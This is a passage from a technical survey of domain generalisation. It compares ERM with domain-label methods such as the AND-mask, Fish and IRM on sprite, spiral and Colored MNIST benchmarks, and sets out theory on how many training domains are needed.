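| Four alternating blocks of 20 | 4 | None | 4.5 degrees apart |
| Every colour alternating | 80 | None | 4.5 degrees apart |

The three arrangements use the same images, colours and number of domains. If the result depends on the length of the colour rule, ERM should learn colour with two or four blocks and shape only when every colour alternates. If it depends on the early push towards an average colour, ERM should learn colour only with two blocks. If it depends only on the spacing of the closest opposite colours, all three arrangements should give the same result.

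The statistical-skew account predicts that a network trained at N = 20 will slowly shift from colour to shape if trained for long enough. Researchers could test this by measuring its accuracy on clashing sprites after 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million steps. If accuracy stays at zero, slow correction is not the reason for the failure.

The description-length account could also predict in advance the number of domains, N, at which ERM switches to shape. Following Marty and colleagues, one would train a network on sprites with random colours to measure the description length of shape, and on plain patches of colour to measure the description length of the colour table at each N. ERM should switch at the N where the two lengths cross, and changing the palette or the type of unit should move the crossing point and the actual switch by the same amount.

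## What happens when the number or diversity of domains is varied

ERM needed about 40 domains to learn shape from the sprites. On other artificial data, it has needed anywhere from a handful to about a thousand. The number of domains alone therefore probably doesn't determine whether ERM succeeds. Most of these experiments also changed something else, such as the number of training examples or the accuracy of the spurious cue in the pooled data.

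### Spirals with a different shortcut in each domain

*Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) reports the highest threshold. Each input is a list of 34 numbers. Two give the position of a point on one of two intertwined spirals, and the spiral determines the label in every domain. The other 32 contain a shortcut. For each domain, the researchers draw 32 random numbers and attach them to every example of one class, then attach the same numbers with the signs reversed to every example of the other class.

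The shortcut takes two values in each domain and predicts the label perfectly, as colour does in CdSprites-N. In the test, every example gets new random numbers, and a network that relies on them scores 50%.

With 32 training domains, ERM did no better than chance on the spirals. A search over learning rates, network sizes and standard remedies for overfitting did not help. When Parascandolo and colleagues increased the number of domains, ERM first succeeded at 1,024. That figure is the best of five runs, whereas the sprite results are averages, so reliable success on the spirals may take even more domains. The AND-mask, a training method that uses domain labels, reached perfect test accuracy with 32 domains.

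Longer training does not explain the success at 1,024 domains. Each domain has 1,280 examples, but the researchers reduced the number of passes through the data from 93 at 32 domains to 2 at 1,024, so the total number of examples processed fell from about 3.8 million to 2.6 million. The number of distinct examples rose from about 41,000 to 1.3 million. However, the AND-mask learned the spirals from the smaller set, and the shortcut would also have worked on any further examples from the same 32 domains.

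### Why the spirals need so many more domains

One reason is that the shortcut has 32 dimensions, while colour has three. With few domains, a single flat boundary can separate the shortcuts of the two classes. Because the classes have opposite shortcuts, only boundaries through the origin matter. Cover's theorem then gives the chance that a suitable boundary exists:

$$P(N) = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{31}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

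This is 100% for up to 32 domains, exactly 50% at 64, and about three in a billion at 128. If ERM were biased only towards flat boundaries, it should have switched to the spirals at around 100 domains. It seems to have needed several times as many, so the networks probably learned a non-linear table of shortcuts first, as they did with the sprites' colours.

Such a table also stays easy to read in 32 dimensions, because random points there remain well separated. Even with 1,024 domains, the nearest shortcut from the other class is typically more than half as far away as the average one. On the alternating colour wheel at N = 40, the nearest colour with the opposite label is only a twentieth as far away as the average one.

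The invariant feature is also harder to learn. One corner identifies a square, but separating the spirals requires a boundary that winds around with them. In the description-length account, the spirals lengthen the invariant rule and the extra dimensions keep each table entry short, and both effects raise the threshold.

Two features of the experiment may raise it further. Unlike the sprite test, which uses only colours from training, the spiral test requires a network to ignore shortcut values it has never encountered. Parascandolo and colleagues also stopped a run early if training accuracy exceeded 97% while test accuracy was below 60%. If they kept this rule when they varied the number of domains, a network that learned the shortcut first could not have switched to the spirals later.

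Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unclear. A threshold of this size may also occur in tasks other than the spirals. Parascandolo and colleagues cite work by Cobbe and colleagues in which agents did poorly on new levels of a computer game unless they had trained on thousands of levels.

### Colored MNIST with up to 192 domains

*Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) extends Colored MNIST from two training domains to as many as 192. The digit still predicts the label with 75% accuracy. Each training domain has about 7,000 images and its own swap rate, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the test domain the swap rate is 50%, so a network that relies on colour scores 50%, while one that relies on the digit scores up to 75%.

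Wang and colleagues found that ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with 4 domains to 72.3% with 10 and 74.4% with 192. Most of the other eight methods they tested followed a similar curve. They interpret the results as support for their theoretical claim that any learning method needs many training domains.

But adding domains also changes how useful colour is in the pooled data. Swap rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 average out towards 50%, where colour and label are unrelated. In the two-bit version of the task from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, the most accurate rule follows whichever cue is better in the pooled data. Colour beats the digit only if the average swap rate is below 25% or above 75%. (In the second case, the network can predict the opposite of what the colour suggests.)

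With two domains, this means that the two swap rates add up to less than 0.5 or more than 1.5. If we plot all possible pairs of swap rates as a square with sides of length 1, these cases are two triangles in opposite corners, each with an area of ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. The chance that colour wins is therefore 1/4. With four domains, the sum has to be below 1 or above 3. Each of these corners of the four-dimensional cube has a volume of 1/4! = 1/24, so the chance is 1/12. For N domains in general, it is

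$$\frac{2}{N!}\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/4\rfloor}(-1)^k\binom{N}{k}\left(\frac{N}{4}-k\right)^N$$

A network that always follows the better cue would score 50% when colour is the better cue and 75% otherwise. The table compares its expected accuracy with the ERM results.

| Training domains | Chance that colour wins | Expected accuracy | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.3% | 72.9% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 74.2% | 71.4% |
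| 8 | 1.2% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 74.9% | 72.3% |
| 192 | practically 0% | 75.0% | 74.4% |

Cancellation explains why a few domains are enough here and why most of the improvement comes from the first domains added. It does not explain the whole curve, because ERM with four domains was about six percentage points below the expected value.

### More domains or more images?

The number of images can account for much of the remaining gap. At 7,000 images per domain, the training set grows from 28,000 images with 4 domains to about 1.3 million with 192. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of images per domain while keeping four domains. ERM scored 50.5% with 2,000 images per domain, 72.6% with 20,000 and 73.7% with 70,000. The last score is almost as high as the one for 192 domains of 7,000 images each.

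Their results also include several combinations with the same total. Each of these has 80,000 training images:

| Training domains | Images per domain | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20,000 | 72.6% |
| 8 | 10,000 | 72.5% |
| 10 | 8,000 | 71.9% |
| 20 | 4,000 | 72.3% |

Using five times as many domains made no visible difference when the total number of images stayed the same. The pattern is similar at 96,000 images, where ERM scored 72.4% with 12 domains and 72.3% with 48. With 96 domains of 1,000 images each, its score dropped to 67.3%. These are single runs, so differences of a point or so mean little. MNIST has only 70,000 digits, so the larger training sets must reuse some, and the totals count coloured images rather than distinct digits.

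Marty and colleagues' account would predict an effect of training set size when, as here, neither cue is perfect. With four domains, colour is still about 62% accurate on average in the pooled data, so a small training set favours the colour rule, which is easier to learn.

ERM did much worse with two domains, at 50.6%. Wang and colleagues report this figure only for a selection method that holds out one training domain at a time, so each network trained on a single domain of 7,000 images. In a single domain, there is a 1/2 chance that colour predicts the label better than the digit does, and 7,000 images may be too few to learn the digits from such noisy labels. Either problem could explain the low score.

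VGG11, a larger network, reached 80.0% accuracy with 192 domains, which suggests a flaw in the data. No network should exceed 75% on new images by more than sampling error, because a quarter of the labels are random flips and colour is uninformative. Most likely, some digits appear in both the training and test data with the same flipped label, so the network can memorise them. The smaller network stayed below 75% in the main experiment, but some of its improvement could have the same cause.

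### When more domains bring the test domain closer

Domains can also help by filling gaps in the training data. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues rotated the digits in each domain by a different angle. They drew the training angles at random between 0 and 90 degrees and tested at 45 degrees. ERM's accuracy rose from 93.5% with 4 domains to 97.5% with 10 and 99.1% with 192.

With N training domains, the average distance from 45 degrees to the nearest training angle is 45/(N + 1) degrees. This distance falls from 9 degrees with 4 domains to 0.2 degrees with 192, so with many domains the network trains on digits rotated almost exactly like the test digits. There is no spurious cue that has to cancel out, and ERM does well even with few domains.

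*Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a similar curve for 2-Moons, a small classification task in which the data change gradually from domain to domain. Test error fell below 10% with 20 training domains and below 5% with more than 50. The method was designed to model how the domains vary, so the result does not give a threshold for ERM.

### Two domains that differ more

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, object that a shortage of domains cannot explain why ERM sometimes does well with only a few. They argue that the important factor is how much the training domains differ. To test this, they kept the number of Colored MNIST training domains at two and varied the swap rates.

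One pair of training domains had swap rates of 10% and 20%, as in the original by Arjovsky and colleagues, and the other had 10% and 50%. In the usual test domain, where the swap rate is 90%, ERM scored 28.3% after training on the first pair and 49.5% after training on the second.

The number of domains is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the improvement. The improvement could come from the greater difference between the domains, but it could also come from colour's lower pooled accuracy. The average swap rate is 15% in the first pair and 30% in the second, so colour's pooled accuracy falls from 85% to 70%. The digit's accuracy is 75%, so for a network that reads digits perfectly, the best rule is to follow colour in the first case and the digit in the second.

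If this were the whole explanation, test accuracy should have jumped from 10% to 75%. The measured change is about a third of that. Zheng and Teng also tried a series of swap rates for the second domain while keeping the first at 10%, and the results show no jump:

| Difference between swap rates | Pooled accuracy of colour | ERM accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 85% | 28% |
| 20 points | 80% | 39% |
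| 30 points | 75% | 41% |
| 40 points | 70% | 49% |
| 50 points | 65% | 54% |

Part of the reason is probably that their networks did not recognise the digits well. A network trained on greyscale images scored only about 65%, against a limit of 75%, so it identified the digit group correctly about 80% of the time (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%). For such a network, colour is still the better cue when its pooled accuracy is 70%, and the two cues tie only in the last row of the table. The change should also be gradual, because a network can rely on the digit when it is clear and on the colour when it is not.

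A further test supports this reading. Zheng and Teng reversed every colour in the test images from the domain with the 10% swap rate. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 28.9% for networks trained on the similar pair, and from 76.3% to 43.6% for those trained on the dissimilar pair. It would fall by 80 points, from 90% to 10%, for a network that used only colour, and would not change for one that used only the digit. The drops of 55 and 33 points suggest that the networks trained on the dissimilar pair relied on colour less but still used it.

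Zheng and Teng report that test accuracy rises significantly with the difference between the domains. However, the pooled accuracy of colour in their series is always 90% minus half that difference, so no statistical analysis of these results can separate the effects of the two on test accuracy.

The same problem affects their other experiment, which uses linear regression. The target $y$ depends on an invariant cause, plus noise with variance 1. The spurious input is $y$ plus noise with a variance $c$ that differs between domains. By their approximate formula, ERM gives the spurious input an average weight of

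$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+c_d}$$

The experiment compared training on three domains, with noise levels $c$ = 1, 2 and 3, against training on thirty, with $c$ from 1 to 30. With thirty domains, the formula's weight on the spurious input falls from 0.36 to 0.10, and the trained model came closer to the true one. But thirty domains that repeated the first three noise levels would leave the weight at 0.36, while a single domain with $c$ = 9 would lower it to 0.10. The weight depends on how noisy the spurious input is on average, not on the number of domains.

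### Changing diversity while the pooled data stay the same

An earlier experiment by Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoids this confusion. It also varied the difference between two swap rates in Colored MNIST, but kept their average at 20%. If one rate was 15%, for example, the other was 25%. Colour therefore always predicted the label with 80% accuracy in the pooled data, compared with 75% for the digit.

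When the two domains are equally large, the pooled data have the same distribution however much the domains' rates differ. ERM ignores domain labels, so it should learn the same colour rule every time. IRM uses those labels, and Choe and colleagues found that it beat ERM as soon as the rates differed at all. Its test accuracy kept improving as the difference grew, and eventually came close to the 70.6% of a greyscale model.

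For ERM, then, a wider spread of swap rates helps only if it changes the pooled data. This is easy to check in Zheng and Teng's experiment. Two identical domains, each with a swap rate of 30%, should give the same ERM result as their pair with rates of 10% and 50%.

### Which experiments isolate the number of domains?

| Experiment | Number of domains | Total training images or examples | Pooled accuracy of the spurious cue |
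|---|---|---|---|
| CdSprites-N | 5 to 50 | Probably grows | 100% |
| Spirals | Up to 1,024 | Grows | 100% |
| Colored MNIST, Wang and colleagues | 2 to 192 | Grows in the main experiment | Falls towards 50% |
| Colored MNIST, Choe and colleagues | 2 | Constant | 80% |
| Colored MNIST, Zheng and Teng | 2 | Constant | Falls from 85% |

None of these studies changes only the number of domains. Wang and colleagues' combinations with 80,000 images come closest, because they hold the quantity of data constant. In those combinations, the number of domains had no clear effect between 4 and 20, but colour's pooled accuracy still depends on the swap rates drawn. Choe and colleagues isolate diversity, but only with two domains.

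In the sprites and the spirals, every new domain brings new values of the spurious cue, so number and diversity increase together. To separate them for ERM, suppose that 40 sprite domains shared only ten pairs of colours, with four domains for each pair. If every domain contains the same sprites, the pooled data are four copies of the data for N = 10. With the same number of weight updates, ERM should fail as it does at N = 10.

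## What training with domain labels adds

At N = 10, ERM learns the sprites' colours, while gradient matching, which uses the domain labels, learns their shapes from the same images with the same network. Several other methods also compare the domains during training, but most of these comparisons cannot distinguish a perfect colour table from a shape rule.

### What averaging gradients loses

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increased, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. ERM averages the gradient over a batch of examples, regardless of domain. Parascandolo and colleagues compare this averaging to a logical OR, because a change that helps in only one domain still contributes to the average.

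One example involves two second-hand books of chess puzzles. A previous owner has marked the solutions with red arrows in one book and written them out by hand in the other. A learner can solve every puzzle by following the arrows in the first book and the handwriting in the second, but then won't know how to solve the puzzles in a third book. A learner who had only the handwritten book would not learn to follow arrows.

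The four-bit example by Shi and colleagues makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose that a linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and trains with the logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes. The first push on each weight (the gradient with its sign reversed) is then:

| Weight | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant bit | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Spurious bit of domain 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
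| Spurious bit of domain 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Averaging halves the push towards each spurious bit and discards the information that the push came from a single domain. With N domains, each spurious push would shrink to 0.20/N, while the push towards the invariant bit would stay at 0.18. Averaging therefore slows the learning of domain-specific cues but does not stop it.

Learning also stops once the loss is low enough, as Parascandolo and colleagues point out. If a network has fitted the data with shortcuts by then, almost no gradient remains for learning the invariant feature.

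### The AND-mask

The AND-mask replaces the logical OR with something closer to an AND. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient separately for each domain.
2. For each weight, compare the signs of its gradient across the domains.
3. If too few domains agree on the sign, set the average gradient for that weight to zero.
4. Update the weights with what remains.

If $g_{d,j}$ is the gradient of domain $d$ for weight $j$, the mask keeps that weight's update when

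$$\left|\sum_{d=1}^{N}\operatorname{sign}(g_{d,j})\right| \ge \tau N$$

The threshold $\tau$ ranges from 0, where the method is the same as ordinary averaging, to 1, where all domains must agree. With ten domains and $\tau$ = 0.8, at least nine must agree.

In the four-bit example, the spurious bit of domain 1 is never on in domain 2, so the gradient for its weight is always zero there. With $\tau$ = 1, the mask blocks every update to this weight, and likewise to the weight for the spurious bit of domain 2. Both weights stay at zero, so the classifier can learn only the invariant bit.

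The mask is also very effective against random noise. If a weight's gradients from ten domains have random signs, the probability that all ten agree is 1 in 512. Averaging would let a weakened version of this noise through at every step.

The AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy on the spirals with 32 domains, and no other method that Parascandolo and colleagues tried matched it. To find out why, they measured the gradients of an untrained network with random weights, using 16 domains. The average gradient correlated only about 0.4 with the gradient due to the spirals alone, because the shortcuts dominated it. Raising $\tau$ removed most of the shortcut signal.

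The mask works even though, with 32 domains, a single flat boundary still separates the shortcuts of the two classes in every domain. That boundary is a compromise that no single domain would produce by itself. For any one input, the shortcut's sign varies at random from domain to domain, so the gradients for the corresponding weights rarely all agree, and the mask makes it hard for the network to learn this boundary.

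The mask ignores the size of a gradient, so a domain with a tiny gradient of the wrong sign can block an update that would help all the others a great deal. It also leaves blocked weights at their random starting values. Parascandolo and colleagues got the most reliable results by combining the mask with a penalty on large weights, which weakens units that happened to respond to shortcuts before training. They do not expect the mask to be practical for every application.

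### Gradient matching and Fish

Shi and colleagues compare the gradients of whole domains instead of the signs for single weights. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the gradients of two domains. A small step of size $\alpha$ that reduces the loss in domain 1 changes the loss in domain 2 by about

$$-\alpha\, G_1 \cdot G_2$$

If the inner product $G_1 \cdot G_2$ is positive, what the network learns from domain 1 also helps in domain 2. If it is zero, the step makes no difference there, and if it is negative, the step does harm. Gradient matching therefore rewards large inner products, averaged over all pairs of domains:

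$$L = L_{\text{ERM}} - \gamma\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} G_i \cdot G_j$$

The constant $\gamma$ weights the alignment term against the ordinary loss. On the four-bit example, training with this objective produced a classifier with 93% accuracy on both training and test data.

Minimising the objective directly is slow, because the gradient of an inner product of gradients involves second derivatives of the loss. Shi and colleagues therefore developed Fish, an approximation that uses only ordinary gradient steps:

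1. Make a copy of the current weights.
2. Go through the domains in random order. For each one, draw a batch from that domain alone and update the copy with an ordinary gradient step of size $\alpha$.
3. Move the original weights a fraction of the way towards the copy, then start again.

Nothing in these steps mentions an inner product, but one appears when we work out where the copy ends up. Take two domains, with domain 1 first. The second step uses the gradient of domain 2 at the point that the first step has reached, which is approximately $G_2 - \alpha H_2 G_1$, where $H_2$ contains the second derivatives of the loss in domain 2. The copy has then moved by

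$$-\alpha(G_1 + G_2) + \alpha^2 H_2 G_1$$

If domain 2 comes first, the last term is $\alpha^2 H_1 G_2$. Both orders are equally likely, and $H_2 G_1 + H_1 G_2$ is exactly the gradient of $G_1 \cdot G_2$, so the average movement is

$$-\alpha(G_1 + G_2) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\nabla(G_1 \cdot G_2)$$

The first part is an ERM step, and the second moves the weights towards greater agreement between the domains. (The paper's appendix prints the two-domain formula with the wrong sign, but the general formula after it is correct.)

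The second part has a factor of $\alpha^2$, so Fish behaves more like ERM as the inner steps get smaller. If the steps are too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate. On the sprites, Fish performed about as well as direct optimisation and ran about ten times faster.

### Do the domain labels do the work?

Fish also differs from ERM in that it takes several steps on a copy of the network and then moves the original only part of the way towards the copy. To find out whether these differences matter, Shi and colleagues ran Fish with randomly mixed groups of images in place of domains. They also tested Reptile, an earlier algorithm for training networks that adapt quickly to new tasks. Reptile takes almost the same steps as Fish, but all the batches in one inner loop come from the same domain.

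| Method | Batches in each inner loop | Test accuracy on sprites, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | Each from a different domain | 100% |
| Fish with random groups | Each a mixture of domains | 50% |
| Reptile | All from one domain | 50% |
| ERM | No inner loop | 50% |

The comparison with random groups is the most informative because it keeps Fish's inner loop and changes only how the images are grouped. A large random group contains sprites of all 20 colours, so learning "pink means square" on one group also helps on the next, and training with Fish favours learning the colour table. When each batch comes from a single domain, pink is absent from the next batch, and what the network has learned about shape is more useful there.

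Reptile is a weaker control. Its test accuracy was 50% at every N, even where ERM learns shape, but its training accuracy was only 56% when N was above 20. It failed to fit the training data with that many domains, so its test accuracy there is not evidence about colour and shape.

On four collections of real images, Fish with proper domains scored between 0.1 points less and 2.1 points more than Fish with random groups. The effect on the sprites is much larger, probably because no colour occurs in more than one domain.

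The domain labels of the sprites are rather arbitrary. If we swapped the oval colours of two domains, so that pink squares were grouped with green ovals instead of purple ones, the pooled data would not change, and Fish would probably work just as well. The labels seem to help because every group contains both shapes and only a few colours.

Some methods may therefore work without the original domain labels. Parascandolo and colleagues also used the AND-mask on ordinary photographs, treating each photograph as its own domain. When the class labels were randomly shuffled, a standard network memorised the training set, but a fairly low threshold for the mask prevented this. With the correct class labels, the network trained with the mask still learned to classify new images. In a batch of 80 sprites at N = 10, only about four would be pink, so the mask might also block a change that helps only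 pink sprites, but they did not try this on the sprites.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues compare domains in terms of the best classifier for each. They split the network into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that turns the representation into a prediction. IRM minimises the total loss over the training domains, on the condition that the same $w$ is the best possible one in every domain:

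$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{d} R_d(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_d(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } d$$

where $R_d$ is the loss in domain $d$. In Colored MNIST, a representation that contains only colour fails this condition. The best prediction for a red digit is "label 1 with probability 90%" in one training domain and "label 1 with probability 80%" in the other. A representation that contains only the digit passes, because the probability is 75% in both.

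The condition is hard to enforce, since checking it means training a separate classifier for every domain. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies all the network's outputs $f$ by a number $s$ and penalises the network if changing $s$ from 1 would reduce the loss in any domain:

$$\sum_d \left[ R_d(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R_d(s f)}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 reached 66.9% accuracy in the test domain, compared with 17.1% for ERM. The comparison was not entirely fair because, according to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, the researchers chose IRMv1's settings partly by its accuracy in the test domain but chose ERM's arbitrarily. IRMv1 still did much better on this task with settings drawn at random for both methods in the paper's own experiment.

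### How many domains IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a linear version of IRM finds a rule that holds in all domains if the training domains are varied enough and there are at least

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

of them. Here $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the representation, roughly the number of independent features it keeps. With 20 inputs, of which the representation keeps ten, the theorem requires 12 domains. The researchers call this pessimistic. In their own experiment of that size, IRM recovered the true weights better than ERM with only three domains.

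The theorem gives a sufficient number of domains but does not cover what happens with fewer. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found an exact threshold for a simple classification problem. Every feature in their model follows a bell curve, centred on opposite values for the two classes. The centres of the invariant features are the same in all domains, while those of the spurious features change. With $k$ spurious features, linear IRM finds the best invariant classifier if there are more than $k$ training domains, and otherwise relies on spurious features.

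Suppose, for example, that two spurious features each have a variance of 1. For the positive class, their averages are (1, 3) in one training domain and (3, 1) in the other, and for the negative class the signs are reversed. Each feature's average changes between domains, but their sum averages 4 for the positive class and −4 for the negative class in both. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in both domains, so the sum meets IRM's condition.

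The sum predicts the label with 99.8% accuracy, whereas an invariant feature with an average of 1 and a variance of 1 would give only 84%. IRM's objective therefore favours the sum. In a new domain with averages of (−2, −2), a classifier that uses only the sum would be wrong 99.8% of the time. Adding a third training domain with averages of (1, 1) prevents this, because no weighted combination of the two features then has the same non-zero average in all three.

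By this count, four domains would be enough for the three dimensions of colour, but the sprite networks are not linear. For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a classifier can look almost perfectly invariant in training, because it uses only the invariant features near the training domains, and still follow the ERM rule elsewhere. With 100 spurious features, such a classifier can differ from the ideal one on as few as four in a million training examples. The proof doesn't show that training would find this classifier, but it does show that IRM's objective offers little protection unless the training domains cover most of the possible ones.

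IRMv1 has a further weakness, because its penalty is easier to satisfy than the original condition. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* demonstrates this with the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The digit is 90% accurate, and the colour swap rates are 20% and 25% in training and 90% in the test. These are the squared-error losses when each method minimises its objective exactly:

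| Method | Training, 20% swaps | Training, 25% swaps | Test, 90% swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 has a higher test loss than ERM. Its solution uses colour, but the penalty is zero because multiplying all the outputs by a common factor would not reduce the loss in any training domain. Adding training domains with swap rates below 28% does not help, because IRMv1 would still choose the same solution.

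The damage is smaller than it looks from the losses, because all three solutions have 90% accuracy in every domain. They all follow the digit whenever the two cues disagree, and differ only in how much colour affects their confidence. In the paper's experiments with real networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

### When every training domain has zero loss

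In all these examples the spurious cue is imperfect, so its relation to the label can vary between the training domains. A perfect colour table leaves no such variation to detect, and it passes nearly every comparison that a method could make between the domains:

| Approach | What it compares across domains | Result for a perfect colour table |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The largest loss in any domain | Zero |
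| Penalty on the variance of the losses | How much the losses differ | Zero |
| IRM | The best classifier for the representation | The same in every domain |
| Domain-adversarial training | The distribution of the representation | The same in every domain |
| Penalty on the variance of the gradients | How much the gradients differ | Zero |

A result by Arjovsky and colleagues leads to the same conclusion for group DRO. They show that, under some technical conditions, minimising the worst loss across domains amounts to minimising a weighted average of the domains' losses. No choice of weights can penalise a rule that makes no errors in any domain.

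Real networks never reach a loss of exactly zero, but the penalties shrink quickly as the loss approaches zero. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 99% on every image, its loss is about 0.01 and its IRMv1 penalty, before multiplication by $\lambda$, is about 0.002. At 99.99%, the loss is 0.0001 and the penalty is less than 0.000001. Raising $\lambda$ does not help, because an equally confident shape network has the same penalty.

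IRM's original condition also fails to rule out colour as the representation when each colour appears in only one domain. The condition requires the label to have the same average for a given value of the representation in every domain where that value occurs. If no colour occurs in two domains, there are no averages to compare. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* cites an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can beat ERM only when the domains overlap substantially.

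Domain-adversarial training tries to make the representation so similar across domains that a second network cannot tell which domain an image came from. The answers of a colour table meet this aim, since they are half "square" and half "oval" in every domain, including the test, where they are worthless. Parascandolo and colleagues found that this method did no better than chance on the spirals, because it could make the domains look alike using only the shortcuts.

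In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) found that most of the algorithms they studied on Colored MNIST made the representations of the training domains alike, but this similarity did not extend to the test domain. They conclude that an invariant representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for success in a new domain.

They also separate several sources of error. One, which they call test set inseparability, is the error that remains even with the best possible last layer for the test domain. It seems to account for most of the supervised network's error in the later sprite experiment, where retraining the last layer helped little. A method that only finds a better last layer would therefore not be enough there.

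These arguments concern the end of training, when the loss is low. Before then, IRMv1's penalty is not zero, so it could in principle steer the network away from colour. But IRM did no better than ERM in the test with two colours per digit label and four training domains. On the spirals, where the shortcut is also perfect, IRM did not reach perfect accuracy even after a search for good settings. Shi and colleagues compared Fish with IRM and group DRO on natural data and on DomainBed, but not on the sprites.

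### How Fish avoids the colour table

The same argument applies to Fish. If the network has learned a perfect colour table, the gradient is zero in every domain, and so are all the inner products. The inner loop then leaves the copy unchanged, and Fish stays at the colour table, as ERM does. Its final objective also does not favour one perfect solution over another. Fish can therefore work only by changing the path of training, so that the network learns shape before it has fitted the data by colour. The same is true of the AND-mask, which has nothing to block once the gradients are zero.

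Shi and colleagues come close to this explanation when they compare their method with a penalty on the variance of the gradients. They note that the penalty makes no difference when the ERM solution is optimal in every training domain, while gradient matching favours other solutions as long as the gradients are aligned. Before the loss reaches zero, large inner products can push the gradient-matching objective below zero, its value at a perfect fit. The method can then favour weights that align the domains' gradients over weights that fit the data better. This preference fades as the network's predictions become confident, because the inner products shrink roughly with the square of the remaining error.

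Directly optimising the objective may be an exception. In that version, Shi and colleagues divided the inner products by the lengths of the gradients to keep the gradients from growing out of control. Fish does not do this. The resulting measure depends only on whether the gradients point the same way, so it need not shrink with the loss. They tracked it for Fish and ERM at N = 15, and it ended higher for Fish. Two networks that label every training image correctly can therefore still differ in how well their tiny remaining gradients agree, and a method that uses this measure might be able to tell them apart.

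If Fish works through the path of training, its starting point should matter. Shi and colleagues trained the sprite networks from scratch, but on several natural datasets they began with ERM and switched to Fish later. The results after different amounts of ERM training were mixed:

| Dataset and measure | ERM on 10% of the data | ERM on 50% of the data | ERM until convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
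| Tissue scans, accuracy | 79.1% | 64.6% | 63.5% |
| Satellite images, accuracy | 21.7% | 31.0% | 32.7% |
| Wildlife cameras, F1 score | 13.7 | 19.0 | 23.7 |
| Online comments, worst-group accuracy | 71.8% | 74.2% | 73.8% |

Only the tissue scans show the expected pattern, and those results varied by about ten points between runs. However, the spurious cues in these datasets are probably imperfect, so Fish may still be able to move away from the solution ERM reaches.

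The sprites would allow a much cleaner test, which is to train a network with ERM at N = 10 until it has learned the colour table and then continue with Fish. If the explanation is right, test accuracy should stay at or near 50%, even though training with Fish from scratch reaches 100%. Switching from Fish to ERM should leave accuracy at 100%. Switching from ERM to Fish at various earlier points would show how soon the network's reliance on colour becomes hard to reverse.

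Domain labels help only if the link between colour and shape differs across domains. If squares are warm-coloured and ovals cool-coloured in every domain, a step that teaches the network "warm means square" in one domain also reduces the loss in the others. The gradients then agree, so neither Fish nor the AND-mask discourages the network from using colour, however many domains there are.

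## How many domains theory says are needed

ERM needed about 40 domains for the sprites and about a thousand for the spirals. Theorists have looked for a more general answer by treating domains the way ordinary learning theory treats examples. They assume a large family of possible domains, such as all the hospitals in a country, and a fixed probability distribution over that family. The N training domains and the test domain are all drawn independently from this distribution.

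Vapnik's guarantee for examples then extends to domains, so a low error on enough random domains implies a low error on most new ones. The number of domains needed, like the number of examples, depends on how many different rules the learner can choose from.

### A lower bound with unlimited data per domain

Wang and colleagues ask how well any learner can do with N training domains and unlimited examples from each. According to their theorem, every learner faces some family of domains on which its expected excess error is at least

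$$c\,\min\left(\frac{m-1}{Nh},\ \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{N}}\right)$$

- The excess error is the learner's error minus that of the best classifier, both averaged over the whole family of domains.
- $m$ is the number of distinct inputs, which all domains share.
- $h$, between 0 and 1, measures how consistent the domains are. Each domain has a preferred label for each input, which agrees with the best overall label with probability $(1+h)/2$.
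- $c$ is a constant, equal to 1/54 in the proof.

The theorem applies when the VC dimension of the learner's class of classifiers is at least $m$ and at most $N$.

The idea is that each domain counts as one vote on an input's label, however many examples it contains. At $h$ = 0.1, the vote is correct in 55% of domains. With unlimited data from 11 domains, all 11 votes are known exactly, but the majority is still wrong 37% of the time. With 101 domains, it is wrong about 16% of the time.

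When $h$ is small, the square root is the smaller term, so halving the excess error takes four times as many domains. For example, with $m = 101$, the formula requires at least 343 domains for an excess error of 1%.

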